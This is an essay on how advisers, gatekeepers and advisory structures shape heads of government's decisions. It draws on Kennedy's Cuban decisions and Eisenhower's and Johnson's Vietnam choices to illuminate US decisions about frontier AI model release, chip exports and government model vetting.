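# How advisers to heads of government shape high-stakes decisions about AI

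## How advice reaches a head of government

Presidents and prime ministers decide on far more subjects than one person can study, so they rely on others to find the facts, set out the choices and pass on objections. Political scientists use the term "advisory system" for the people, offices, meetings and papers through which a leader receives information and options. Haney (2005), in *Foreign-Policy Advising*, traces the modern study of these systems to a few books from the 1970s and early 1980s. Much of the work since then concerns American presidents, war and foreign policy.

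Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) now pass through the same systems. In 2025 and 2026 the White House had to decide whether the government should examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, before their makers release them, and whether American firms could sell advanced AI chips to China. Such a decision may depend on the evidence, on the leader's own convictions, or on who spoke to the leader last, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Earlier cases are useful because historians can often read the memoranda and minutes.

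### What advisers do with information

Leaders have more information than they can attend to. *Embracing the Maverick* (da Vinha and Dutton, 2022) identifies managing and processing that information as a president's main difficulty. Staff therefore cut it down. According to *Where's that Team of Rivals?* (2013), an essay on the political science website Good Authority, each level of review simplifies what it passes upwards, so some issues never reach the president and others arrive with certain options already removed. The president then chooses freely among the options that remain. Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush, understood this and shaped the choices early, which made his later lobbying easier and sometimes unnecessary.

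Objections are especially easy to lose on the way to a head of government, because people can stop them just by not passing them on. The usual remedy is an official whom scholars call a neutral or honest broker. The political scientist James Pfiffner explains in *Presidential Decision Making* (2005) that the broker presents the main options to the president fairly, including those whose supporters are absent. The broker may also give an opinion, as long as it does not distort anyone else's case. If colleagues stop trusting the broker, they try to reach the president privately, and the orderly process breaks down.

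### Access and gatekeepers

Access is the ability to put a view to the leader directly, in person, by telephone or in writing. A gatekeeper, often the chief of staff in the White House, controls which people and papers get through. High office does not guarantee access. Donald Regan, Ronald Reagan's Treasury secretary for four years, complained that he never once saw the president alone. He worked out the administration's economic philosophy from speeches and newspapers. *The President's Chief of Staff* (Pfiffner, 1993) reports the complaint and remains a good guide to how gatekeeping works in practice.

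Under Dwight Eisenhower, official policy gave every cabinet member direct access to the president, but the chief of staff, Sherman Adams, usually had the final say on which people and papers reached him. Adams's successor let more people in and gave Eisenhower more detail, so the advice the president received changed with his chief of staff. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, sat in on cabinet members' meetings with the president and took notes. By the time of these meetings, the staff had often presented the agenda to Nixon in a way that secured the outcome they wanted, even if the visitor wanted a different one.

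Control over a leader's paperwork and schedule can matter more than formal authority over policy. When Reagan's aides divided up White House responsibilities after the 1980 election, Edwin Meese got cabinet rank and jurisdiction over both foreign and domestic policy. James Baker became chief of staff, with control over hiring and firing staff, the president's schedule and all the paper going in and out. Pfiffner argues that Baker had the advantage in the administration's deliberations, even though Meese seemed to have got a much better deal, because the process often determined the policy under a president as detached as Reagan.

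An adviser's influence also depends on timing. Cheney got involved early, while the options were still forming. An adviser can also try to speak to the leader last. Reagan's staff had to guard against this because he tended to trust whatever people told him and could be swayed by his most recent visitor. Research by William Newmann, which Haney summarises, found that on the policies they care about most, presidents are likely to control the pace, define the content and exclude participants. If that holds for AI, the fewest advisers will take part in the decisions with the highest stakes.

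Pfiffner drew two lessons from this history. The first is that a modern White House needs a chief of staff. Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter both tried to do without one, but Ford gave up after a year and Carter after two. The second is that a domineering chief of staff leads to trouble. Adams, Haldeman, Regan (who had swapped jobs with Baker in Reagan's second term) and John Sununu (who served under George H. W. Bush) all resigned under pressure. I put less weight on the second lesson than on the first.

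Adams resigned over gifts from a textile manufacturer, and Pfiffner himself writes that the staffing system did not cause the Watergate scandals. The four resignations show that tightly controlling access to a leader makes enemies, but they are weaker evidence about whether it leads to bad decisions.

Access to a leader does not by itself show influence over policy, because leaders choose whom they see. An adviser may be in the room every day because the leader already agrees with them, so that access results from the leader's view rather than shaping it. Da Vinha and Dutton studied five foreign policy decisions from Donald Trump's first term and concluded that he increasingly sought out information that confirmed his existing beliefs and replaced people who challenged them. A review by Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, treats influence as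 depending on how centralised the decision is and how leaders select their advisers.

### Three ways to organise advice

In *Managing the White House* (1974), Richard Tanner Johnson compared six presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon, and found three basic ways of organising advice. Most later writers start from these three.

Nixon's White House followed the formalistic model, in which information passes up a hierarchy, each adviser keeps to one field, and the president decides largely from written briefs. In *Managing the White House*, Johnson called Nixon's version "ordered utopia", according to a Kirkus review from the year the book came out. The model produces thorough analysis, covers many subjects and saves the president's time. Its typical failure is to isolate the president. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled that Nixon usually decided alone from memoranda,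 or with a few close aides, and hated to confront colleagues with whom he disagreed.

Roosevelt preferred competition among his advisers. He gave several people overlapping assignments, allowed little communication among them, and went around cabinet members to question their subordinates. A president who works this way hears a great deal and keeps control of the final decision. But the method takes up the president's time, can slow decisions and, according to Good Authority, risks a backbiting culture among the staff.

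John F. Kennedy used a collegial model, in which advisers work as a team, argue in front of the president and speak outside their own specialities. The president sees the trade-offs directly, and Johnson thought the resulting policies were usually both sound and politically feasible. But the president must take an active part and keep the argument going. A close team can also fall into groupthink, Irving Janis's name for a group's tendency to seek agreement instead of examining alternatives.

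Johnson did not rank the three models. In *Decisionmaking in the White House*, Dickinson and Yuen (2013) write that most presidents since have chosen some variant of the formalistic model, gaining efficiency but making less informed decisions. They want scholars to take the competitive model more seriously. Alexander George had proposed another remedy, multiple advocacy, in which advocates with comparable resources argue rival options before the leader.

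The main criticism of the models is that real presidencies mix them. Schwall (2018), in *21st Century Javelin Catchers*, observes that many presidents use different models in different policy areas. Reagan's administration is the best example. Schwall classes it as formalistic, Good Authority says that its first-term trio of Baker, Meese and Michael Deaver served the purpose of a competitive system, and Pfiffner calls the same arrangement collegial. All three descriptions are defensible, which suggests that the labels fit particular decisions better than whole presidencies.

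Newmann found that presidential administrations begin with formal meetings between departments and later shift important decisions to a small group of trusted advisers. Barack Obama promised a "team of rivals" in 2008, but by mid-2011 observers were describing his national security staff as a "corps of consensus".

Trump's second term fits none of the models neatly. *One battle after another* (2026), a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that the administration dismantled the process by which departments jointly vetted foreign policy options, and that factions now compete to sell the president their preferred outcome as a win. Roosevelt also had his advisers compete, but he did it to find things out. In the paper's account, Trump's factions have little reason to tell him what is wrong with their own proposals.

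### Good preparation and good results

Process quality is how well an advisory system prepared a decision, judged by the options, information and objections that the leader considered, regardless of how the decision turned out.

Suppose a prime minister must either let a company release a new AI model now or hold it back for three months of tests. Advisers estimate that release now has a 90 per cent chance of bringing £10 billion in benefits and a 10 per cent chance of leading to misuse that costs £30 billion. On average, release brings 0.9 × £10 billion − 0.1 × £30 billion = £6 billion, while delay brings a certain £4 billion. On these figures release is the better choice, even though it has a one in ten chance of losing £30 billion.

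An inquiry that looked only at the loss would condemn a sound decision. It would do better to examine the basis for the 10 per cent estimate of misuse. The two options have the same expected value when the chance of misuse is 15 per cent, so an adviser with good grounds for putting it at 20 per cent would have reversed the choice, because release would then be worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = £2 billion. If a gatekeeper kept that adviser out, the preparation was poor regardless of how the release turned out.

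In a passage that Pfiffner quotes, Eisenhower claimed only that good organisation was "effective in minimizing the chances of failure". Because this is a claim about probability, a single success or disaster cannot prove or disprove it.

### The AI decisions that reach a leader

Four kinds of AI decision are likely to need a president or prime minister:

1. Release: whether, when and under what conditions a company may put a frontier model into use. The leader may rule on one model or set a procedure for all of them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register, belongs here.
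2. Export: whether companies may sell advanced chips, or the models themselves, to buyers in other countries. A government can stop future sales but can seldom recover what has already shipped.
3. Limits on training: whether to restrict the building of more powerful models. The leader has to decide before the model exists, so the evidence consists largely of forecasts.
4. Response to an AI emergency: what to do within hours or days about an event caused by an AI system or by people using one. There may be no time to widen the circle of advisers, and whoever already has access will supply most of the advice.

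### Experts with a stake in the answer

Leaders have always taken advice from interested parties. Generals advise on wars they will fight, and drug companies know more about their medicines than anyone else. But drug regulators can legally demand trial data and employ people who know how to read it. With frontier models, the companies that want to sell them hold much of the expertise and much of the evidence, including how a model was trained, what it did in internal tests, and what the next one can do. Probably only a few officials could check a company's claim about an unreleased model, and they would need access to the model.

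The American government has begun to review AI models itself. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, cited unnamed sources who said that a review process within the Commerce Department had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The process is voluntary. In August, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House planned to share the details of its vetting framework only with a select group of companies. Independent experts cannot tell a president that a test is too weak if they have never seen it.

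The companies do not all want the same thing. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on model oversight. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop the order, and that OpenAI had supported it. According to PBS, Trump said he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Such disagreement can help a leader, because rival firms have the knowledge and the motive to expose each other's weak claims. A leader gets much less of this help where the firms' interests coincide, for instance on who should bear the cost of an accident.

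Company leaders also have access that few outside critics can match. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), the president announced his new AI task force the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. Curi describes rival camps inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development. If that is right, Wiles, the official best placed to act as a neutral broker, also has a side in the argument. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, played down the divisions and said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win.

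Kupor also told Curi that the worst course would be to regulate as if knowledge were static. The facts about AI do change within months, so a briefing paper from the spring may describe models that their makers have replaced by autumn. This pace of change is a fair argument against writing technical details into law. It also strengthens the companies' position, because when the official paper is out of date, the people who built the model usually have the newest information.

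## Kennedy's two Cuban decisions, 1961 and 1962

Relying on experts who have a stake in the answer is an older problem than AI. In April 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's southern coast, hoping to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. The CIA had planned the invasion and supplied most of the evidence that it would work. Castro's forces defeated the exiles in three days.

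Eighteen months later President Kennedy, who had approved the landing, learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He got them removed without a war. The usual lesson is that Kennedy's administration fell into groupthink, saw the consequences and "righted the ship", as a writer for the website History News Network put it. The comparison is attractive because the president and many of his advisers were the same, but by October 1962 Kennedy had replaced the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and Richard Bissell, who ran the invasion project. Kennedy had also been in office for 21 months, compared with three at the time of the landing.

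### The CIA as planner and judge

Kennedy inherited the project from Dwight Eisenhower, who in March 1960 had approved a slow, secret build-up of guerrillas inside Cuba with a budget of $4.4 million. By the time of the landing, the CIA had turned it into a seaborne assault, and it had cost more than $46 million. The CIA's inspector general traced how this happened in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* (Kirkpatrick, 1961). Castro's police had broken up most of the resistance that the exiles were supposed to help, so the planners came to argue that the landing itself would set off an uprising.

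The whole plan now depended on that uprising, and the planners themselves judged how likely it was. The project already had an intelligence section, but in September 1960 the project's chief created a second one under the Marine colonel who was preparing the assault. The new unit collected and interpreted reports from across the government. The head of the older section was not invited to staff meetings, could not enter the war room and was not cleared to see aerial photographs. Kirkpatrick thought a senior analyst with no part in the invasion should have interpreted the reports. Meanwhile, other parts of the government estimated that Castro had an army of 32,000 men and a militia of 200,000.

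The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have provided a second opinion. They later said that they had received the final plan only orally, so their staffs could not analyse it properly, and that they had regarded the operation as the CIA's business. General Maxwell Taylor's group, which conducted the main inquiry for Kennedy, found in *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961) that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings, without considering written operational plans or arranging a record of their decisions.

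The evening before the landing, Kennedy ordered the dawn air strikes meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force cancelled unless there were overriding reasons to keep them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Bissell and the CIA's deputy director, Charles Cabell, and offered to let them telephone the president. They declined, although the project's military chief had just warned Bissell that cancelling the strikes would be disastrous. Rusk concluded from their refusal that the strikes could not be vital.

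Kirkpatrick's colleagues disputed his report. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) compares it with the rebuttal by Tracy Barnes, Bissell's assistant, who argued that the plan could have worked if the strikes had not been cancelled. Barnes had helped to run the project, and Kirkpatrick was rumoured to want Bissell's job, so neither was disinterested. But Taylor's group also concluded that the exiles could not have held their 40-mile beachhead for much longer, even with control of the air. The CIA's planners knew that the exiles might face 13,500 regular troops within twelve hours.

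Warner thinks the deepest error was an assumption that nobody discussed. He draws on the historian Piero Gleijeses to explain that the White House expected the exiles to escape into the countryside and fight as guerrillas if the landing failed. CIA officials said they believed this too, but tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send in American troops rather than let the exiles lose. Kennedy had publicly ruled that out five days before the landing.

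### Janis's explanation

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to know how such able people had approved a plan as weak as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He attributed it to groupthink, in which members of a close group hold back their doubts, often without noticing, because they value the group and have come to trust its judgement. He distinguished this from keeping quiet for fear of punishment.

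*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) describes several conditions that, in Janis's theory, make groupthink likely. The group is close-knit, cut off from outside experts and poor at searching for information. Its leader steers it towards a favoured answer. Its members are under stress, have little confidence in themselves and see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

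Janis, in *Groupthink*, describes eight symptoms. Most of his examples come from the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Janis's example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
| Shared rationalisations | Before Pearl Harbor, American naval commanders in Hawaii convinced themselves that Japan would not dare to attack. |
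| Belief in the group's own morality | The meetings passed over the moral doubts of two critics, Arthur Schlesinger and Senator William Fulbright. |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force and that Castro could not suppress an uprising. |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let CIA officials rebut each doubt at once, without asking whether anyone else shared it. |
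| Self-censorship | Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, wrote down his objections but asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had widely differing assumptions about the plan and did not find this out. |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections. Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. |

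Janis also proposed nine remedies. He wanted the leader to avoid stating a preference at the start, ask every member to act as a critic, and appoint a devil's advocate at each meeting. To bring in fresh opinion, he suggested inviting outside experts, having members consult trusted colleagues in their own departments, and setting up separate groups to study the same question. He also wanted the group to split into subgroups from time to time, spend a whole session on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions, and hold a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts before the final choice. He admitted that these remedies could cause leaks or prolong a debate when a crisis needed a quick answer.

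### The doubts Kennedy heard

In documents opened since then, the advisers appear less silent than in Janis's account. On 28 January 1961, hours after Kennedy's first formal briefing as president, McNamara questioned whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the day's meetings. In early February Kennedy twice asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, whether the departments had settled their differences, and he wanted to hear about any that remained, according to a National Security Archive chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation. On 8 February Bundy replied that the CIA and the Defense Department were enthusiastic and the State Department much cooler. On 17 February Kennedy called for a study of all possible alternatives.

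The objections continued until shortly before the landing. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, dated 31 March, Chester Bowles (1961) told Rusk that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing". Bowles was one of the three officials whose warnings, according to Janis, Rusk kept from the group. But General Gray, an officer who took part in the planning, noted that Rusk and Fulbright both opposed the plan in front of Kennedy on 4 April, so Rusk was not simply protecting a consensus. Gray wrote his notes, which the State Department printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963*, Volume X, on 9 May, about three weeks after the defeat, so they are weaker evidence than minutes taken at the time.

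Schlesinger also put his objections in writing, but he hedged them. In an earlier memorandum to Kennedy, he had warned that the world would blame the United States for any invasion, however well disguised, but he also suggested ways to limit the damage, including luring Castro into attacking first. On 5 April he told Kennedy that he opposed the landing, but only because its risks "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning it, an objection mild enough that a president could feel free to go ahead.

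Kennedy responded to the political objections by making the invasion less conspicuous. He wanted it to look like an internal uprising, so the planners changed it to a night landing and moved it from Trinidad, near mountains where the exiles might have survived as guerrillas, to a swampy area with a usable airfield. He also limited the air strikes for the same reason. These changes made the invasion easier to deny but reduced its chance of success. Kirkpatrick blamed the CIA for never telling Kennedy that success had become doubtful.

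This sequence fits the main alternative to Janis's explanation. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the case using declassified papers, oral histories and memoirs, and concluded that the advisers' wish to stay united mattered less than Janis had thought. Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid political losses and damage to his reputation. Calling off the invasion would also have hurt him politically, because hundreds of disappointed exiles would have told the world that he had lost his nerve.

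Experiments have given groupthink only limited support. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Groups told to limit their discussion predictably did so, but liking one another had little effect on how groups decided. Few experiments found that groupthink conditions led to worse decisions, and none confirmed the full chain from causes to symptoms to bad decisions.

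Janis gives a convincing account of Schlesinger's silence in meetings, which Schlesinger himself bitterly regretted. Kramer better explains why Kennedy went ahead after hearing that several advisers disagreed. If Kramer is right, encouraging more dissent would not have been enough, because Kennedy also needed someone independent to tell him how each political concession affected the chance of military success.

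### Six days in secret

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of 16 October. He called together about a dozen advisers, whom he later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He did not tell the public until the evening of 22 October, so the group had six days to argue before newspapers, Congress and allies began pressing for an answer.

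Kennedy stayed away from some meetings. He kept to his public schedule, including campaign trips, partly to hide the crisis and partly, in the usual account, so that his presence would not inhibit people. While he was away, the committee divided into teams. One wrote the case for a naval blockade and another the case for an air strike, and they exchanged papers and criticised each other's work. The group also heard from people outside the government, such as the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, and from specialists on the Soviet Union, including Llewellyn Thompson, who had until recently been ambassador in Moscow.

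Kennedy's two decisions differed most clearly in how he tested the military plan. In March 1961 Bissell presented four courses of action from the CIA, including the one it preferred. The following month Kennedy cancelled the air strikes without speaking to the officers running the invasion. On 21 October 1962 he questioned Walter Sweeney, the general whose aircraft would have carried out the air strike on the missiles. Sweeney expected the strike to succeed but could not promise that it would destroy every missile. Kennedy therefore knew that the Soviet Union might fire any that survived.

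Kennedy had twelve weeks to consider the Bay of Pigs, so extra time cannot explain why he made a better decision in 1962. During those weeks he was under growing pressure to act. The exiles were becoming restless, Guatemala wanted them off its territory, the rainy season was approaching, and American newspapers were already reporting the preparations. In October 1962 secrecy held off much of this kind of pressure, and Kennedy used the time to compare real alternatives.

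The six days probably changed Kennedy's mind. On 16 October he told his advisers that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. By 22 October he had chosen the blockade, which stopped further shipments and left him free to attack later. This change is the best evidence that the procedure mattered, but it cannot independently confirm Janis's remedies, because he took many of them from the missile crisis.

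### What the tapes changed

Much of the familiar story of the missile crisis comes from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, published in 1969. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) summarises the traditional version, in which he discredited the advocates of an attack by comparing it with Pearl Harbor and later devised the reply that ended the crisis.

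President Kennedy had secretly recorded the meetings at the White House. Sheldon Stern, the longtime historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he calls the account of the meetings in Robert Kennedy's memoir largely fictional. On the first day, Robert Kennedy argued that bombing the missile sites was too weak a response and pressed for an invasion. He did worry about the comparison with Pearl Harbor, but the moral question never dominated the discussion, though he later claimed it had. Stern adds in another essay that the Joint Chiefs never supported the blockade.

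The committee therefore did not reach agreement on a moderate policy through debate. The tapes from 27 October are even harder to reconcile with the standard lesson. The day before, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. Now he also demanded that it withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers urged him to refuse the second demand, but he overruled them and secretly accepted it.

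President Kennedy settled the terms that evening with a smaller group in the Oval Office. Robert Kennedy then told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, provided the promise stayed secret. According to Bundy's later account, nine men, including the president, knew about the promise. Vice President Lyndon Johnson and the new CIA director, John McCone, did not. Later writers praised the committee's procedure, but the president had excluded much of the committee when he made the concession that helped end the crisis. He had reason to keep it secret, since a public trade might have angered Turkey and the other NATO allies. The secrecy also meant that Janis and many other early students of the crisis were explaining the settlement's success without fully knowing its terms.

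Kennedy taped meetings at the White House, but his advisers held many sessions without him at the State Department, where nobody taped them. They supposedly spoke most freely in those sessions, but the evidence for this comes mainly from participants' recollections. Stern has shown that the best-known memoir badly misreports meetings that can be checked against the tapes.

### Procedure, caution and luck

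The procedure was mostly responsible for Kennedy's move from an air strike to a blockade in the first week. On 27 October his own caution mattered more. A president who followed the majority of ExComm would have rejected the trade and moved closer to an attack. Hearing the members' objections in full may have helped Kennedy overrule them with confidence.

Kennedy was more cautious in 1962 than when he approved the Bay of Pigs. One likely reason is that he had learned how little an agency's confidence in its own plan was worth. The stakes were also far higher, because Khrushchev could destroy American cities, while Castro could only humiliate the United States. Most presidents would probably be more careful when facing a nuclear threat, whoever organised their meetings.

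Judging only the thirteen days of the missile crisis leaves out the decisions that led to it. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) quotes Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the start of the crisis. Kennedy had talked about removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey but went ahead with activating them, and Stern considers this a key reason Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba.

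Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's White House counsel and a member of ExComm, did not think other presidents should necessarily copy the committee. He called it the best arrangement for Kennedy and added that Eisenhower had been more comfortable with a far more structured system (exchange reproduced in Wilt 2021, *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos*). Pfiffner notes that the political scientist Meena Bose compared the two presidents' systems and judged Eisenhower's superior.

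Luck also mattered, more than anyone on ExComm knew. Cuba held more than 40,000 Soviet troops, several times the American estimate, with short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The same day, American destroyer crews enforcing the blockade dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Some of those aboard the submarine later recalled that the captain had wanted to fire the torpedo and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had helped to talk him out of it, though their accounts differ. The blockade created this danger even though it was the more cautious of the two options that ExComm had debated.

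## Eisenhower and Johnson on war in Vietnam, 1954 and 1965

The effects of Kennedy's procedure and his experience are hard to separate in the two Cuban decisions. *How Presidents Test Reality*, by the political scientists Burke and Greenstein, instead compares Dwight Eisenhower's refusal to enter the war in Vietnam in 1954 with Lyndon Johnson's decision to fight there in 1965. Both presidents faced a likely Communist takeover and heard advisers argue for and against intervention, but their ways of taking advice differed about as much as those of any two modern presidents.

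Burke and Greenstein worked from declassified records and interviews with participants. They looked for explanations in the president's character, his advisory system and the politics of the time. They judge Eisenhower's advisory system to have been better than Johnson's. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed in front of him and had to answer one another, while Johnson's disagreed at least as much but seldom had to answer each other's arguments directly.

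### Eisenhower's council and the Solarium exercise

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president. Under Eisenhower it met almost every week, and he usually chaired the meetings. A Planning Board of senior departmental officials wrote a paper on each subject before the council discussed it. Where the departments disagreed, the paper could set out their rival positions, so members knew the points of dispute before the meeting. Robert Cutler, a Boston banker, ran this system as Eisenhower's first special assistant for national security affairs, a post now called national security adviser.

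Eisenhower talked constantly with a few people, above all his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and settled many urgent or delicate matters with them in private, outside the council. The council let a wider group hear the same arguments and learn how the president was thinking. Many contemporaries saw only the formal council process and thought Eisenhower simply approved what his staff gave him.

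His most ambitious use of competing advice came early. In May 1953 Eisenhower and a few colleagues, meeting in the White House solarium, decided to have three teams each make the best possible case for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union. The teams worked at the National War College for about six weeks:

- George Kennan's team argued for containment, much as under Harry Truman. Kennan had devised that policy, and Dulles had just eased him out of the State Department.
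- Major General James McCormack's team proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Communist forces crossed it.
- Vice Admiral Richard Conolly's team wanted to push Soviet power back through political, economic and covert pressure.

On 16 July the teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials in a session that took most of the day. He then summed up the arguments himself. The strategy he approved in October was closest to Kennan's but relied more on nuclear weapons. It largely dropped the idea of forcing the Soviet Union back, which Republicans had promoted in the 1952 campaign.

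Each team had a staff, secret intelligence, several weeks to work and a guaranteed hearing, much more than a lone sceptic gets in a meeting. It is unclear whether the exercise changed Eisenhower's mind. He probably doubted the case for pushing the Soviet Union back before the teams began, and he may have wanted his colleagues to hear it refuted. He also had no deadline.

### Dien Bien Phu

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement fighting French rule, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in north-western Vietnam. France wanted American bombers to save it. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured an air strike, but most of the other chiefs did not, and General Matthew Ridgway of the army strongly opposed intervention.

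The council had been discussing Indochina since the winter. In January Eisenhower had told it that he could not imagine sending ground troops, because the war would absorb whole divisions. Everyone present therefore knew early on that an advocate of intervention would have to overcome this objection.

Some of the crucial steps in April took place outside the council. On 3 April Dulles and Radford met leaders of Congress, among them Lyndon Johnson, who then led the Senate's Democrats. The congressmen would not support intervention unless allies joined in. The next evening Eisenhower met a handful of advisers at the White House and set his terms for intervening: Britain and other allies had to take part, and France had to keep fighting and give the Indochinese states full independence. On 5 April he turned down an urgent French request for a strike, and later that month Britain refused to join.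 On 29 April Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid programme, urged the council to intervene alone if necessary, and Eisenhower argued against him at length. The garrison fell on 7 May.

*How Presidents Test Reality* analyses unilateral and multilateral intervention separately. Eisenhower had all but ruled out intervening alone. He left joint action open, but it failed largely because Britain refused to take part. If Britain had agreed and France had accepted his terms, the same careful procedure might have taken the United States into the war.

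George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, considered the advocacy over Dien Bien Phu "unusually vigorous and effective" but admitted that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. The main exception was Ridgway's detailed study of what a war would require, which he seems to have submitted in late April, after Eisenhower had decided. Eisenhower knew that Ridgway was preparing the study and knew his views, which may have had some influence on the decision.

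### Johnson's lunches

Johnson feared leaks and preferred to consult a small circle. He discussed Vietnam at regular Tuesday lunches with Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, who had kept the posts they held under Kennedy. The group did not work from Planning Board papers, which Kennedy had done away with, and lower-level officials often had to work out from their bosses' remarks what the president wanted.

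In February 1965, after guerrillas attacked an American base at Pleiku, Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam and soon afterwards a sustained bombing campaign. Marines landed in March to guard an airfield, and in April Johnson allowed them to go on the attack. *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (Logevall, 2004) reports that by mid-May 47,000 American troops were in the country and the ceiling had risen to 82,000.

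General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked in June for a far larger force. On 1 July Johnson received papers with three different proposals. McNamara wanted to expand the war. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted to cut American losses and seek a settlement. Bundy's brother William, an assistant secretary of state, suggested holding at roughly the existing level. Meetings began on 21 July and continued for several days. Ball told Johnson that the United States could not win, and Johnson brought the group back that afternoon to hear him out. A few days later Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer whom Johnson trusted, also warned him against a ground war.

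Johnson then approved 50,000 more troops at once and privately agreed to another 50,000 before the end of the year. He also authorised Westmoreland to hunt for the enemy.

The July debate was less open than it looks on paper. On 17 July, before the meetings began, Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson currently intended to approve the larger deployment. Logevall adds that historians attach too much importance to July, because the war was already under way. By the time Johnson considered withdrawal most fully, he already had tens of thousands of troops in the field, and every month of fighting had made withdrawal harder to choose.

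### The tolerated dissenter

Ball had long doubted the war. In October 1964 he wrote a memorandum of more than 60 pages attacking the assumptions behind American policy and gave it to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy. Johnson did not see it until the following February, after he had begun bombing.

After that, Ball repeatedly put his objections to Johnson, who read them closely. James Thomson, who worked on Asia for the NSC staff, later described what happened to Ball as domestication. Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the devil's advocate and periodically asked him to state his case. Ball felt that he had done his duty, the others felt that they had listened to the other side, and the escalation went on. Ball's objections were sincere, and he wrote in his memoirs that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not take it for a real split.

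Vice President Hubert Humphrey fared worse. He argued against bombing the North in February 1965, and in a memorandum to Johnson he pointed out that a president who had just won a landslide was politically strong enough to cut his losses. Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official at the time, recalled that the White House received Humphrey's views "with particular coldness" and shut him out of its inner councils for some months, until he decided to support the administration's policy. Other officials could see that they might be shut out too if they disagreed.

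Thomson even claimed that Johnson's advisers settled on bombing although he had asked them for all the options. As evidence against this, George notes that Johnson had made it clear more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If the advisers were offering him what they knew he wanted, his goal was more to blame than his lunches with them.

Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war, took this argument further. He argued that the system had worked, because presidents generally knew that victory was unlikely and kept fighting to avoid the political damage of defeat. This is the most serious challenge to an explanation based on procedure. Ball, Humphrey and Clifford did warn Johnson that the war would go badly, but Gelb's account does not show that Johnson ever saw a worked-out plan for leaving that estimated the damage at home and abroad as carefully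 as the Pentagon estimated troop needs.

### Two different wars

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the advisory system, because too much else had changed. In 1954 France was fighting the war, and Eisenhower had ended an unpopular war in Korea the year before. By the start of 1965 the United States had supported South Vietnam for a decade and had more than 20,000 military personnel there. Eisenhower was a five-star general who could overrule an admiral without worrying that the public would trust the admiral more. Johnson had no such standing, and in July 1965 he had major domestic bills before Congress that an open fight about Vietnam might have endangered.

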